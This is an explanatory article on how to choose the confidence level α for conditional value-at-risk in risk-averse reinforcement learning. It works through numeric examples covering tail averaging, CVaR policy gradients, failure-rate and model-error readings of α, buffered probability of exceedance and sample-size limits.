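# Choosing the CVaR Confidence Level in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning

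## What the CVaR level measures and which choices it involves

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent works through episodes, such as games, car journeys or growing seasons. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the return is the total reward of one episode (many methods give later rewards less weight). Chance plays a part in most environments, so the same policy produces different returns in different episodes. The return is therefore a random quantity, R, and training usually aims to maximize its expected value.

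Policies with the same expected value can differ a great deal in their bad episodes. Petrik's tutorial *Safe RL* (2023) gives the example of a farm choosing how much pesticide to apply. Each episode is a year, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. The example's three policies all have an expected profit of $1,000 for the season, but their profit distributions are quite different, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

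Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes instead of all of them. The user must choose a level α, between 0 and 1, that determines what fraction of outcomes counts as worst. The measure comes from finance, where *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) applied it to investment portfolios. CVaR is also called mean shortfall or tail VaR.

### Ten returns at four levels

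Suppose that a policy has ten equally likely returns, here in order from worst to best:

−18, 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13

| Level α | Episodes in the tail | Calculation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 60 / 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | worst five | (−18 + 2 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | worst two | (−18 + 2) / 2 | −8 |
| 0.1 | worst one | −18 / 1 | −18 |

At α = 1, the tail is the whole list and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, the better episodes drop out of the average, and CVaR falls towards the worst return. In this list, it reaches the worst return at α = 0.1 and stays there for smaller α. With a continuous distribution of returns, it keeps falling as α approaches 0.

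The upper edge of the tail is called value-at-risk (VaR). It is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value such that at least a fraction α of the probability lies at or below it. In the list, VaR at α = 0.2 is 2. Petrik explains that a VaR of −1.2 at that level means that the return is at least −1.2 in 80% of cases. VaR does not depend on how bad the other 20% are. If the worst return in the list were −180 instead of −18, VaR at α = 0.2 would still be 2, while CVaR would drop from −8 to −89.

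### Two ways to define it

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define CVaR as the average of all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(R) dβ

For a continuous return, this equals E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)], the expected return given that the return falls in the tail. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) starts from this shorter form. Petrik warns that the shorter form is wrong for discrete returns, as the ten returns show. At α = 0.15, the tail should hold one and a half episodes. VaR is 2, so the shorter form averages −18 and 2 to get −8. The integral gives −18 full weight and 2 half weight, so the result is (−18 + 1) / 1.5, or about −11.3.

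The second definition, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev, turns CVaR into the answer to a small optimisation problem:

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − E[(η − R)⁺] / α }

Here η (eta) is a trial threshold. The shortfall (η − R)⁺ is the amount by which a return R falls below the threshold, or zero if the return is above it. E averages the shortfall over all episodes. Only a small fraction of episodes have any shortfall, and dividing by α corrects for this.

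Raising η by one point adds one point to the first term. It also adds one point of shortfall in every episode below the threshold, at a cost equal to the fraction of such episodes divided by α. Gain and cost balance when exactly a fraction α lies below η, so the maximum sits at VaR. For the ten returns at α = 0.2, a threshold of 0 gives −9, a threshold of 2 gives −8, and a threshold of 9 gives −11. (Anything from 2 to 6 also gives −8, because no return lies in between.)

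The two extremes follow from the same formula. At α = 1, the best threshold η lies at or above the highest return, so the shortfall is η − R in every episode, η cancels, and E[R] remains. As α approaches 0, the penalty per point of shortfall grows without limit, which pushes the best threshold down to the worst return.

When η is fixed, this form reduces to an ordinary expected value. Luo and Delage describe how several recent methods use this property to train on every episode instead of only those in the tail.

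### How the level changes the best policy

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the role of α with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points. A longer route avoids the zone.

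The agent loses an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points to the guard. The average loss is 12.8 points over the worst half of episodes and 32 over the worst fifth. The formula for the exponential distribution gives an average loss of about 76 points at α = 0.05 and 128 at α = 0.01. If both routes have a fixed length and the detour takes sixteen extra steps, the short route has the higher CVaR at every level above 0.4, and the long route has the higher CVaR at every level below.

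So α sets the trade-off between ordinary performance and protection against bad episodes, but the best policy need not change smoothly with α. In this simplified maze, the long route is best at both 0.3 and 0.05, but the best route changes between 0.45 and 0.35.

### Two notations

Papers define α differently, and a reader who assumes the wrong definition can draw the opposite conclusion from a result. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, average the worst 1 − α of their samples, so α = 0 is risk-neutral. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their policy with α = 0.1 coped best with disturbances. That policy was barely risk-averse, because it was trained on the worst 90% of samples. A reader who takes α to be the tail fraction would think it was trained on the worst 10%.

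Work on losses usually follows the same pattern. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, train a Bitcoin trading agent and average the losses in the worst 1 − α. With c for their level, to keep the two apart, and X = −R for the loss, the η formula reads as follows in each convention:

Returns, tail fraction α: CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − E[(η − R)⁺] / α }

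Losses, confidence level c: CVaR_c(X) = min over y of { y + E[(X − y)⁺] / (1 − c) }

Setting c = 1 − α and y = −η makes the second line the negative of the first. For the ten returns, a confidence level of 0.8 gives a CVaR of 8 in losses, which corresponds to the −8 in the table.

The term "confidence level" doesn't show which convention a paper uses either. Tamar and colleagues use it for the tail fraction, although in the second convention a confidence level of 95% means a tail of 5%. The safest check is to find out which value gives the ordinary mean. From here on, α is always the tail fraction, so α = 1 gives the mean, smaller values are more cautious, and a confidence level of 95% in the second convention becomes α = 0.05.

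### Whole episodes or single steps

A second ambiguity is what CVaR applies to. Static CVaR takes the worst fraction of whole episodes, ranked by total return. Dynamic, or nested, CVaR applies the measure again at every step, to the reward plus the value of what follows, so the same α means something different.

If an episode has two steps, each with an independent 20% chance of losing 10 points, both losses occur in 4% of episodes and exactly one occurs in 32%. At α = 0.2, static CVaR averages the worst 20% of episodes, made up of the 4% with two losses and another 16% with one, so it is −12. Nested CVaR uses the worst 20% of outcomes at each step, which is −10 both times, for a total of −20. Static CVaR is −20 only when α is 0.04 or below.

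Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, choose the static form because it is easier to interpret when setting a degree of risk aversion. Dynamic CVaR, they note, is simpler to optimise step by step but can produce behaviour that is too conservative or too optimistic. Petrik adds that two policies with identical distributions of returns can receive different nested scores. For someone who has to justify a value of α, these are strong reasons to prefer whole episodes, and CVaR below refers to whole-episode returns unless the text says otherwise. (The trading agent of Wu and colleagues uses the dynamic form, so its levels do not translate into fractions of episodes.)

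With the static form of CVaR, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, because that affects whether the episode's return will fall in the tail. Mead and colleagues therefore added the running total to the agent's observations. Tamar and colleagues left it out and still obtained sensible policies.

### One CVaR policy gradient update

Most of these methods are variants of the CVaR policy gradient, which Tamar and colleagues introduced. The policy has adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and assigns a probability to each action. One update goes as follows.

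1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record each return R_i.
2. Sort the returns and take the one in position αN, rounded up, as the estimated quantile q.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight R_i − q, its distance below the quantile.
5. Multiply each weight by the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that episode's actions more probable. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move the parameters a small step along the sum.

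In symbols, the estimated gradient is

(1 / αN) Σ_{i: R_i ≤ q} (R_i − q) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t})

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters.

Every weight is zero or negative, so the update makes the actions of bad episodes less probable. If the ten returns were a batch with α = 0.5, the quantile would be 8 and the five weights would be −26, −6, −2, −1 and 0. The episode that returned −18 would dominate the update, while the one that returned 13 would have no influence, however good its actions were. At α = 0.2 only the worst episode has a nonzero weight, and at α = 0.1 every weight is zero, so the policy would not change. Real batches are larger, but small levels still leave few tail episodes and a risk of a vanishing gradient.

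The subtraction of q in step 4 is essential. Ordinary policy gradient methods can subtract any constant from the return without changing the expected gradient. This does not hold in the tail, because a change in the policy also moves the quantile and so changes which episodes count. Tamar and colleagues give an example with a normally distributed return of mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by one raises CVaR by one, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the expected value of the estimate is about 1 − 0.8θ, because returns in the lower half are on average 0.8 below θ. (Their appendix mistakenly prints a plus sign instead of the minus.) At θ = 5 that is about −3, and training would make the policy worse.

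The method was tested on Tetris with α = 0.05 and batches of 1,000 games, so each update used only the 50 worst games. Clearing a single line earned 1 point and clearing four at once earned 16, which made waiting for a large clearance rewarding but risky. Compared with a policy trained by ordinary policy gradient from the same starting point, the CVaR policy had a lower average score and a higher CVaR. It avoided deep wells, which are empty columns that earn many points when a piece fills them but raise the height of the board.

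### Target, training and evaluation level

The Tetris experiment used the same number for the target, training and evaluation levels, although these can differ. The target level is the level at which the designer wants the policy to do well. The training level is the α in the update above, and the evaluation level is the one at which the designer scores a finished policy.

The training level may differ from the target level because a small α can slow learning or stop it. In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues had a target of 0.05 but began training at 1 and reached 0.05 only after 80% of the updates. Training at the target level from the start doesn't guarantee a good result at that level. In a driving game with a target of 0.01, the standard method did this, and its policy had a lower CVaR at 0.01 than a policy trained only to maximize the mean.

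Policies are usually evaluated at the target level, and often at α = 1 as well, to show how much the caution lowers average performance. Tamar and colleagues scored both of their Tetris policies at both levels. If the target is so small that hardly any test episodes land in the tail, a designer might also have to score at a higher level, but the result is then evidence about a milder standard than the one the designer set.

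In a paper, "trained with α = 0.05" may refer to the target level, the final value of a schedule, or a constant used in every update. Only the target level reflects how much the designer wants to avoid bad episodes. Raising the training level to get learning started does not change that preference.

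## Deriving a level from a tolerance for catastrophe

People who deploy a policy often know what rate of catastrophe they can accept before they have thought about α. For example, a contract or a regulator might allow one disaster in a million episodes. That rate doesn't determine α, and two simple policies show why.

Policy A always returns 10. Policy B returns 12 with probability 0.98 and −40, the disaster, with probability 0.02. B has the higher mean, 10.96. At any level of 0.02 or more, B's tail holds all of the disasters and enough ordinary episodes to fill the remaining space, so

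CVaR_α(B) = [0.02 × (−40) + (α − 0.02) × 12] / α = 12 − 1.04/α

The CVaR of A is 10 at every level. The two policies tie at α = 0.52, and B has the higher CVaR above that level and A below it. When α is 0.02 or less, B's tail contains only disasters, so its CVaR is −40.

| Level α | Share of disasters in B's tail | CVaR of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 10.96 | B |
| 0.52 | 0.038 | 10 | tie |
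| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | −8.8 | A |
| 0.02 | 1 | −40 | A |
| 0.001 | 1 | −40 | A |

A designer would choose the same policy here with a level of 0.4 as with 0.001, although the two numbers seem to reflect very different attitudes to risk. CVaR also does not distinguish a rare disaster from a common one when the level is below the disaster rates of the candidate policies. At α = 0.01, a policy that ended in disaster in half of its episodes would have a CVaR of −40, the same as B.

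### The level and the size of the loss

The calculation for B works for any policy with one kind of disaster. Let p be the probability of the disaster and D the drop from an ordinary return to the disastrous one, which is 52 points for B. As long as p is no greater than α,

CVaR_α = ordinary return − (p/α) × D

The disaster therefore has a weight of p/α, instead of the p it has in the ordinary mean. Stanko and Macek (2019) state in *Risk-averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, for discrete returns in general, CVaR multiplies the probability of each of the lowest returns by 1/α or 1/p, whichever is smaller. The weight of the worst outcome can't exceed 1, so B's value stops falling at α = 0.02.

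Now let m be the number of points by which the risky policy beats the safe one in an ordinary episode (2 points for B over A). The safe policy has the higher CVaR whenever

α < pD / m

In these formulas α and D appear only as the ratio D/α, so halving the level has the same effect on the comparison as doubling the drop. At α = 0.05, B's CVaR is −8.8. A risk-neutral designer would get the same value for B by scoring the disaster 1,040 points below an ordinary episode instead of 52.

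This matters most when disasters are rare. Suppose B's disaster happens once in a million episodes instead of once in fifty. The next table shows how low the disaster's score must be before the designer gives up B's two extra points and chooses A.

| Level α | Disaster score below which A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | about −2,000,000 |
| 0.05 | about −100,000 |
| 0.01 | about −20,000 |
| 0.001 | about −2,000 |
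| 0.0001 | −188 |
| 0.00001 | −8 |

If the score stays at −40, a level of 0.05 lowers B's value by about 0.001 points, and the designer who chose 0.05 to guard against catastrophe still picks B. So α = 0.05 means little until someone has scored the loss. Scoring was easy in the guarded maze of the previous section because the guard's payment and the penalty for walking were measured in the same points. A death or a wrecked power station has no such ready-made score, so whoever sets it at −40 or −100,000 makes a large part of the safety decision before anyone chooses α.

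The formula can also be solved for the level. If t is the highest disaster rate that the designer tolerates, the level at which B loses to A at exactly that rate is

α = tD / m

With t at one in a million and the disaster at −40, this gives α = 0.000026. With the disaster at about −100,000, it gives 0.05. With the disaster at −3,000,000, it gives 1.5, which isn't a valid level, because even a designer who maximized the plain mean would reject B at the tolerated rate. The same tolerance therefore gives very different levels even for a single pair of policies. Training compares many policies with different values of m, so no single α puts the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable at the tolerated rate in every comparison.

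Setting α equal to t doesn't help either. At α = 0.000001, a designer who maximizes CVaR prefers B only if B's disasters occur less than once in 26 million episodes, far stricter than the stated tolerance.

The level and the score are interchangeable only for the disaster itself, so α is not redundant. Suppose policy C returns 12 half of the time and 9 the other half. It has no disasters, and its mean of 10.5 is higher than A's. But its CVaR is 9 at every level of 0.5 or below, and A has the higher CVaR at every level below 0.75. A designer who lowers α to deal with a rare catastrophe therefore also penalizes this harmless variation, whereas rescoring the catastrophe and keeping the mean would leave C ahead of A. The advantage of a low level is that it also covers bad outcomes that nobody thought to score individually, provided that they show up in the return.

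### Reading α as a limit on the failure rate

A common argument connects α directly to a probability of failure. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, state it for four-legged robots and a failure threshold of zero. For any threshold r it reads:

if CVaR_α(R) ≥ r, then P(R < r) ≤ α

The reasoning is short. If more than a fraction α of episodes returned less than r, every episode in the tail would lie below r, and so would their average. (Zeng and Dixit write P(R ≤ 0) instead of P(R < 0). That makes no difference for continuous returns, but a policy that always returned exactly 0 would be a counterexample.)

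By this implication, setting α = 0.000001 and requiring a CVaR of at least r guarantees that a policy meets a tolerance of one in a million. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can meet the tolerance and still fail the CVaR requirement. With r = 0 and a tolerance of 5%, policy B meets the tolerance because it falls below zero in only 2% of episodes, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −8.8, far below the required 0.

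For a policy with B's two outcomes, a CVaR of at least 0 requires p to be at most 0.23α. Setting α to one in a million therefore limits p to one in 4.3 million. If the designer changes the disaster's score from −40 to −100,000, the same α limits p to one in 8.3 billion. The designer's tolerance is the same in both cases, so the difference in strictness again comes from the score.

The gap can also be small. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, use a two-step example to show why limits on average cost are unsafe. At each step the agent may move, which earns one point of reward and adds one point of cost, and the limit on the expected total cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step satisfies this limit, yet its cost reaches 2 in 81% of episodes. If the limit applied instead to the CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.05, a policy that moved with the same probability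 at both steps could reach a cost of 2 in at most 4.75% of episodes, close to the nominal 5%. The two percentages are close because the worst cost is barely over the limit, whereas catastrophes usually exceed it by much more.

The implication also depends on the policy having to pass a test, which many training methods don't include. If a method maximizes CVaR at α = 0.05 and ends at −8.8, then at most 5% of episodes return less than −8.8, but this doesn't limit how many return less than zero. Zeng and Dixit do impose a constraint, maximizing the mean return while requiring the CVaR to stay above a bound. But their bound is a moving average of the policy's own α-quantile, updated throughout training. This keeps the constraint active as the robot improves, but it also means that the bound doesn't mark any particular kind of fall that the designers had decided was intolerable.

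Yang and colleagues leave the designer to choose the level α and the cost limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust a system while it runs to hold its CVaR at a target. Their algorithm, which they apply to investment portfolios and to toxic output from language models, also takes both the CVaR level and the target as inputs. In either method, a tolerated failure rate could supply the level, but someone would still have to choose the limit or target. The level would also have to be as small as the tolerance. At a level of one in a million, a million episodes would put only one episode in the tail on average.

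### Reading α as a margin for model error

CVaR can also be written as an ordinary expected value under the wrong probabilities. For returns, this dual form is

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of E[ξR], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and the second condition keeps the total probability at 1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) states that the probability of any outcome can grow by a factor of at most 1/α. CVaR is the lowest mean return that any change of probabilities within this cap can produce.

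For policy B at α = 0.05, the cap is a factor of 20. The most harmful change raises the probability of disaster from 0.02 to 0.4, and the mean becomes 0.4 × (−40) + 0.6 × 12 = −8.8, which is the CVaR in the table. At α = 0.52, where the two policies tie, the factor is about 1.92 and the disaster probability is about 3.8%. The choice between A and B therefore depends on evidence about whether B's true disaster rate could be more than 1.92 times the rate in the simulator.

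This is the most promising proposed link because it gives α a meaning that engineers could investigate. If they have reason to think that their simulator understates the probability of any bad episode by at most a factor of ten, they should set α = 0.1.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow et al., 2015) extends the argument to episodes with many steps, where errors can enter at each step. The result can be described as a game against an adversary who changes the transition probabilities. The adversary starts the episode with a budget η. At each step it may multiply the probabilities of the possible next states, but no multiplier may exceed the remaining budget. The budget is then divided by the multiplier of the state that actually occurred, so the product of the multipliers along the episode can never exceed η. The lowest mean return that the adversary can force is the CVaR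 at α = 1/η.

In the two-step example from the previous section, each step had an independent 20% chance of losing 10 points, and CVaR at α = 0.2 was −12. The matching budget is 5. If the adversary uses all of it on the first step, the chance of a loss there rises from 20% to 100%, while the chance at the second step stays at 20%. The expected total is then −10 − 2 = −12. Nested CVaR, which gave −20, corresponds to an adversary who receives a new budget of 5 at every step.

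*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method on this game. One network learns the policy, another learns the adversary, and the designer sets the adversary's budget to 1/α. *ACREL* proves that if both players reach the game's equilibrium, the policy is optimal for CVaR at level α, and that a policy close to equilibrium is close to optimal. The proof requires a simulator that lets the adversary read and change its transition probabilities.

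One weakness of using this link to derive α is that small errors compound. If the probabilities at each step may be 5% too low, the factor over ten steps is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, and α is 0.61. Over a hundred steps, the factor is about 130 and α is below 0.008. An engineer who can defend the 5% figure may still have trouble defending either value of α, because the calculation assumes that all the errors are in the harmful direction. Errors that partly cancel would justify a larger α.

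A more serious problem is that the adversary can only multiply the probabilities already in the simulator, so an event with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever the budget. Godbout and colleagues state explicitly that the adversary may change the odds only among states that were already reachable. Policy A always returns 10 in the model, so its CVaR is 10 at every α, even if the real A has a failure that the simulator lacks. This reading of α therefore offers no protection against catastrophes that nobody modelled, which are a large part of what people fear.

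The calculation also no longer includes the tolerance itself. Two companies with the same simulator would derive the same α, even if one accepted a disaster in every thousand episodes and the other only one in a million. The factor describes how wrong the model may be, not how much harm is acceptable once the model is right. How far the extra probability lowers the CVaR still depends on the disaster's score.

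Zeng and Dixit doubt that anyone can choose the level well in advance. They argue that because deployment conditions are unknown, any level fixed beforehand is likely to be too optimistic or too conservative. After deployment, their robot therefore selects among policies trained at different levels. This is reasonable if the robot can tolerate a few bad episodes while it finds a suitable policy, but it is less useful to a designer when the first bad episode would be the catastrophe.

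### Starting from an intolerable return

Instead of choosing α and computing the CVaR, a designer can name an intolerable return and solve for α. The result is the buffered probability of exceedance, which Mafusalov and Uryasev, in *Buffered probability of exceedance*, define as the probability of a tail whose average equals the threshold. For returns and a threshold r that lies between the worst return and the mean, it is the level α at which

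CVaR_α(R) = r

For policy B and a threshold of 0, this means 12 − 1.04/α = 0, so α is about 0.087. The actual probability that B returns less than 0 is 0.02. With a threshold of 10, α is 0.52, the level at which B ties with A.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2019), in *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging*, use a formula that makes the difference between 0.087 and 0.02 easier to understand. Rewritten for returns, it is

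buffered probability = min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ max{0, 1 + λ(r − R)} ]

For B the best λ is 1/12. An ordinary episode then contributes 1 − 12/12 = 0, and a disaster contributes 1 + 40/12, or about 4.3. Multiplying this by the disaster rate of 0.02 gives 0.087. The buffered probability is a failure rate in which a bad failure counts as several failures and an episode just above the threshold counts as a fraction of one.

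Rockafellar and Uryasev illustrate buffered probability with hurricanes that reach land in the United States. About 4% of them cause more than $50 billion of damage, but the worst 10% cause $50 billion on average. The ordinary probability of exceeding $50 billion is therefore 0.04, and the buffered probability is 0.1. They think the ordinary probability may mislead people about how serious a risk is.

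The idea began in structural engineering. *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2010) compares two designs that both carry a load of 100 and have a mean strength of 150. In the first, strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. In the second, strength is never below 98.4. Both fail with probability 0.000429, but the first is short by more than 2 units of strength in over half of its failures, and the second never is. The buffered failure probability is 0.00113 for the first design and 0.000965 for the second, so unlike the ordinary failure probability, it ranks the second as safer.

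Taking severity into account is useful, but this approach still requires choosing a level. Requiring a buffered probability of at most t is the same as requiring CVaR at level t to be at least r, which is the earlier failure-rate test, so the designer still needs both r and t. Minimizing the buffered probability instead would remove t, but then a policy's ordinary performance would count for very little. Policy A never returns less than 0, so its buffered probability is zero, and it would be chosen over a policy that returned 1,000 in ordinary episodes and had a disaster once in a billion.

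A practical argument for this approach is that people often find a target, such as a fixed sum or a competing benchmark, much more natural to specify than a parameter for risk tolerance, as Brown and Sim (2007) argue in *Satisficing measures for analysis of risky positions*. They propose judging investments by how well they meet a goal, and show that such measures are dual to classes of risk measures. Their argument is plausible for α. A farmer probably knows the income below which the farm fails, but has probably never thought about whether the worst 5% or the worst 10% of seasons should count.

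Their measures can also be interpreted in terms of model error. For CVaR, B's buffered probability of 0.087 corresponds to a factor of 1/0.087, or about 11.5, so B's mean return stays above zero until disasters become 11.5 times as frequent as expected. A decision-maker may find this factor more useful than the level itself, but would still have to judge whether 11.5 is enough.

### Borrowing a level from an existing standard

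Where a field already has an accepted standard of caution, a designer can choose the α that reproduces it. In the best-known case, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced VaR at a 99% confidence level in its market-risk rules with expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) at 97.5%. In the convention used here, the rules moved from VaR at α = 0.01 to CVaR at α = 0.025.

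If a bank's returns are normally distributed, VaR at 0.01 lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean and CVaR at 0.025 lies 2.34 below it, so switching from the first to the second makes almost no difference.

The match depends on the normal distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. Its VaR at 0.01 is 4.54 units below the centre and its CVaR at 0.025 is 5.04 below, so the newer rule is about 11% stricter. For policy B, VaR at 0.01 is −40 but CVaR at 0.025 is −29.6, so the newer rule makes B look safer. If B's disaster rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, VaR at 0.01 would be 12, unaffected by the disaster, and CVaR at 0.025 would be 1.6.

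A designer who copies 0.025 from the bank rules therefore also copies a conversion that may be wrong for a reinforcement learning problem. Rare catastrophes produce return distributions that look more like B's than like a bell curve. The training method can also assume a bell curve. Yang and colleagues approximate the distribution of future costs as normal because this gives CVaR a simple formula. For B's returns, that formula would understate the losses, so a designer who chose a strict level would get a much milder one. At α = 0.05 it would give a CVaR of about −4 instead of the true −8.8, and at α = 0.02 about −7 instead of −40.

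Even an exact match to 99% VaR justifies 97.5% expected shortfall only if 99% was the right level, and the matching calculation provides no evidence that it was. A standard for trading losses is also a questionable guide for a robot that can injure someone.

### Asking people, or starting from a permitted failure rate

The remaining option is to get the number from the people who bear or regulate the risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev remark that contracts and regulations often stipulate a permitted probability of failure.

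Rockafellar and Royset do convert such a rate into a level directly. Where a design rule caps the failure probability at some value, they propose that engineers cap the buffered probability at the same value. Here, the permitted rate becomes α and the failure threshold becomes the required CVaR. They accept that this is conservative but say that the overestimate is usually modest. In their two designs, the buffered probability is 2.2 and 2.6 times the actual failure probability, and in another example, with a normal distribution, it is 0.38 when the actual probability is 0.16. The overestimate is modest for structures whose strength varies smoothly, but not for policies whose failures are rare and extreme. For B, the buffered probability is more than four times the actual one, and it would be 34 times if the disaster were at −400 instead of −40.

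Preferences are harder to convert into a confidence level. One could ask a decision-maker how often B's disaster would have to happen to make A and B equally attractive. If the answer is once in a thousand episodes, the formula pD/m gives a level of 0.001 × 52 / 2 = 0.026.

A second question tests whether that number is meaningful. Suppose the disaster returns −400 instead of −40. With α = 0.026, the decision-maker should now be indifferent at a rate of about one in 7,900. If the answer is one in 100,000, the implied level is about 0.002, and no single α fits both answers. One could restore the fit by lowering the larger disaster's score to about −5,200, on the grounds that the decision-maker evidently regards it as worse than −400. But then, as expected from the formula, the questions have determined only the ratio D/α, not α itself.

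Questions about harmless variation avoid the scoring problem, because everyone can agree on what 9 and 12 points are worth. But they can't distinguish between small levels. Policy C, which has equal chances of 12 and 9, has a CVaR of 9 at both 0.05 and 0.01. To tell these two levels apart, the interviewer needs outcomes with probabilities of a few percent or less, and if those outcomes are catastrophes, the scoring problem returns.

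### A design preference or a justified number

Given these difficulties, a designer might treat α as a design preference, trying several levels and choosing the one whose behaviour looks right. There is a reasonable case for this. For rare disasters, only the ratio of loss to level affects the choice, so there may be no correct value of α on its own. CVaR is also easy to explain. Godbout and colleagues consider this an attraction in safety-critical work, where non-experts may have a say in the design and can understand "the average of the worst 5%" without training in statistics.

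But the person who sets the preference is often not the person who suffers the disaster. A patient or a regulator can reasonably ask why the level is 0.05 and not 0.01, and "we liked how it behaved" is a poor answer, particularly from a company that earns more when its policy is less cautious. An outsider can check a failure rate against records, but not an attitude to risk. An average of −8.8 over B's worst 5% of episodes is easy to explain, but someone who hears it doesn't learn that one episode in fifty ends at −40.

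The reply seems right about what a safety decision needs, but the choice of α doesn't have to provide all of the justification. A tolerated disaster rate works better as a separate requirement, tested by counting disasters or by a method designed for rare events. The level α then only has to set how the policy trades ordinary performance against performance in the tail. If the designer has evidence about the simulator's errors, it is sensible to use it when choosing the factor 1/α.

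The same formula also gives the disaster rate that any chosen α permits. At α = 0.05, with the disaster at −40, a designer who maximizes CVaR will choose B for its two extra points as long as disasters occur in fewer than αm/D = 0.19% of episodes, or about one in 520. That limit is more than 1,900 times higher than one in a million, so a designer who had promised the lower rate would have to change the score, the level or the method.

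## How small a level the data can support

A lower level gives disasters more weight but leaves fewer episodes in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues ran 400 episodes before each update. The tail holds 20 of them at α = 0.05 and 4 at α = 0.01. The episode at the quantile has zero weight in the CVaR policy gradient, so the standard update uses at most 19 episodes at α = 0.05 and at most 3 at α = 0.01.

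The update always uses the worst four episodes in a batch, but some or all of them may fall outside the policy's true worst 1%. The number of episodes in a batch that fall within that 1% varies by chance, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and about 1.8% of batches contain none.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. A disaster with probability 0.001 is absent from about 67% of batches of 400 episodes, since 0.999⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.67. Greenberg and colleagues' driving experiment had 500 updates, or 200,000 episodes, which would contain about 200 such disasters if the rate stayed the same. But most updates would use a batch without a disaster, and the policy could drift back towards the risky behaviour during those updates.

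Evaluation is easier in one respect, because the policy no longer changes and the designer can pool all the test episodes. Verifying a low failure rate still takes many episodes, regardless of α. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes on average has a 5% chance of getting through about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes with no failures. If one episode fails, the designer needs about 47,000 in total. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes with no failures.

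### The error of a CVaR estimate

For a large number of episodes N, the variance of the estimated CVaR is approximately

[tail variance + (1 − α)(VaR − CVaR)²] / (αN)

The tail variance is the variance of the returns inside the tail. Dividing it by αN gives the usual error of an average over αN episodes. The rest of the formula accounts for uncertainty about where the tail begins and how many sampled episodes belong in it.

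Both parts follow from the η formula in the first section. Near its maximum, a small error in the threshold hardly changes the result, so one can fix η at the true VaR and consider only the average shortfall. An episode has a positive shortfall with probability α and no shortfall otherwise. The positive shortfalls have mean VaR − CVaR, and their variance is the tail variance. The variance of an episode's shortfall is therefore α × [tail variance + (1 − α)(VaR − CVaR)²]. Averaging over N episodes divides this by N, and the 1/α in the η formula divides it by α². At α = 1, the second term in the brackets is zero, which leaves the ordinary variance of a mean.

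Suppose the worst fifth of a policy's returns has an exponential tail with a scale of 10. Then at every level up to 0.2, the distance by which tail returns fall below VaR has a mean and standard deviation of 10. With 400 episodes, the variance of the CVaR estimate at α = 0.05 is (100 + 0.95 × 100) / 20 = 9.75, so the standard error is about 3.1.

| Level α | Tail episodes out of 400 | Standard error with 400 episodes | Episodes needed for a standard error of 1 |
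|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 1.5 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 2.2 | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.1 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 7.1 | 19,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | too few to estimate | 199,900 |

The estimate is also slightly too optimistic on average, because it uses whichever threshold gives the highest value on the sample. In this example the bias is about 0.2 points at α = 0.05 and 1.2 points at α = 0.01, both small compared with the random error.

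An exponential tail is a fairly kind case, since the severe outcomes are continuous with the mild ones. Policy B from the previous section, which returns 12 in ordinary episodes and −40 in disasters, is less kind. When the disaster rate p is no greater than α and an ordinary episode is D points better than a disaster, the standard error is

(D/α) × √(p(1 − p)/N)

With B's disaster rate of 0.02, a level of 0.05 and 400 episodes, this gives 7.3 points, when the CVaR itself is −8.8.

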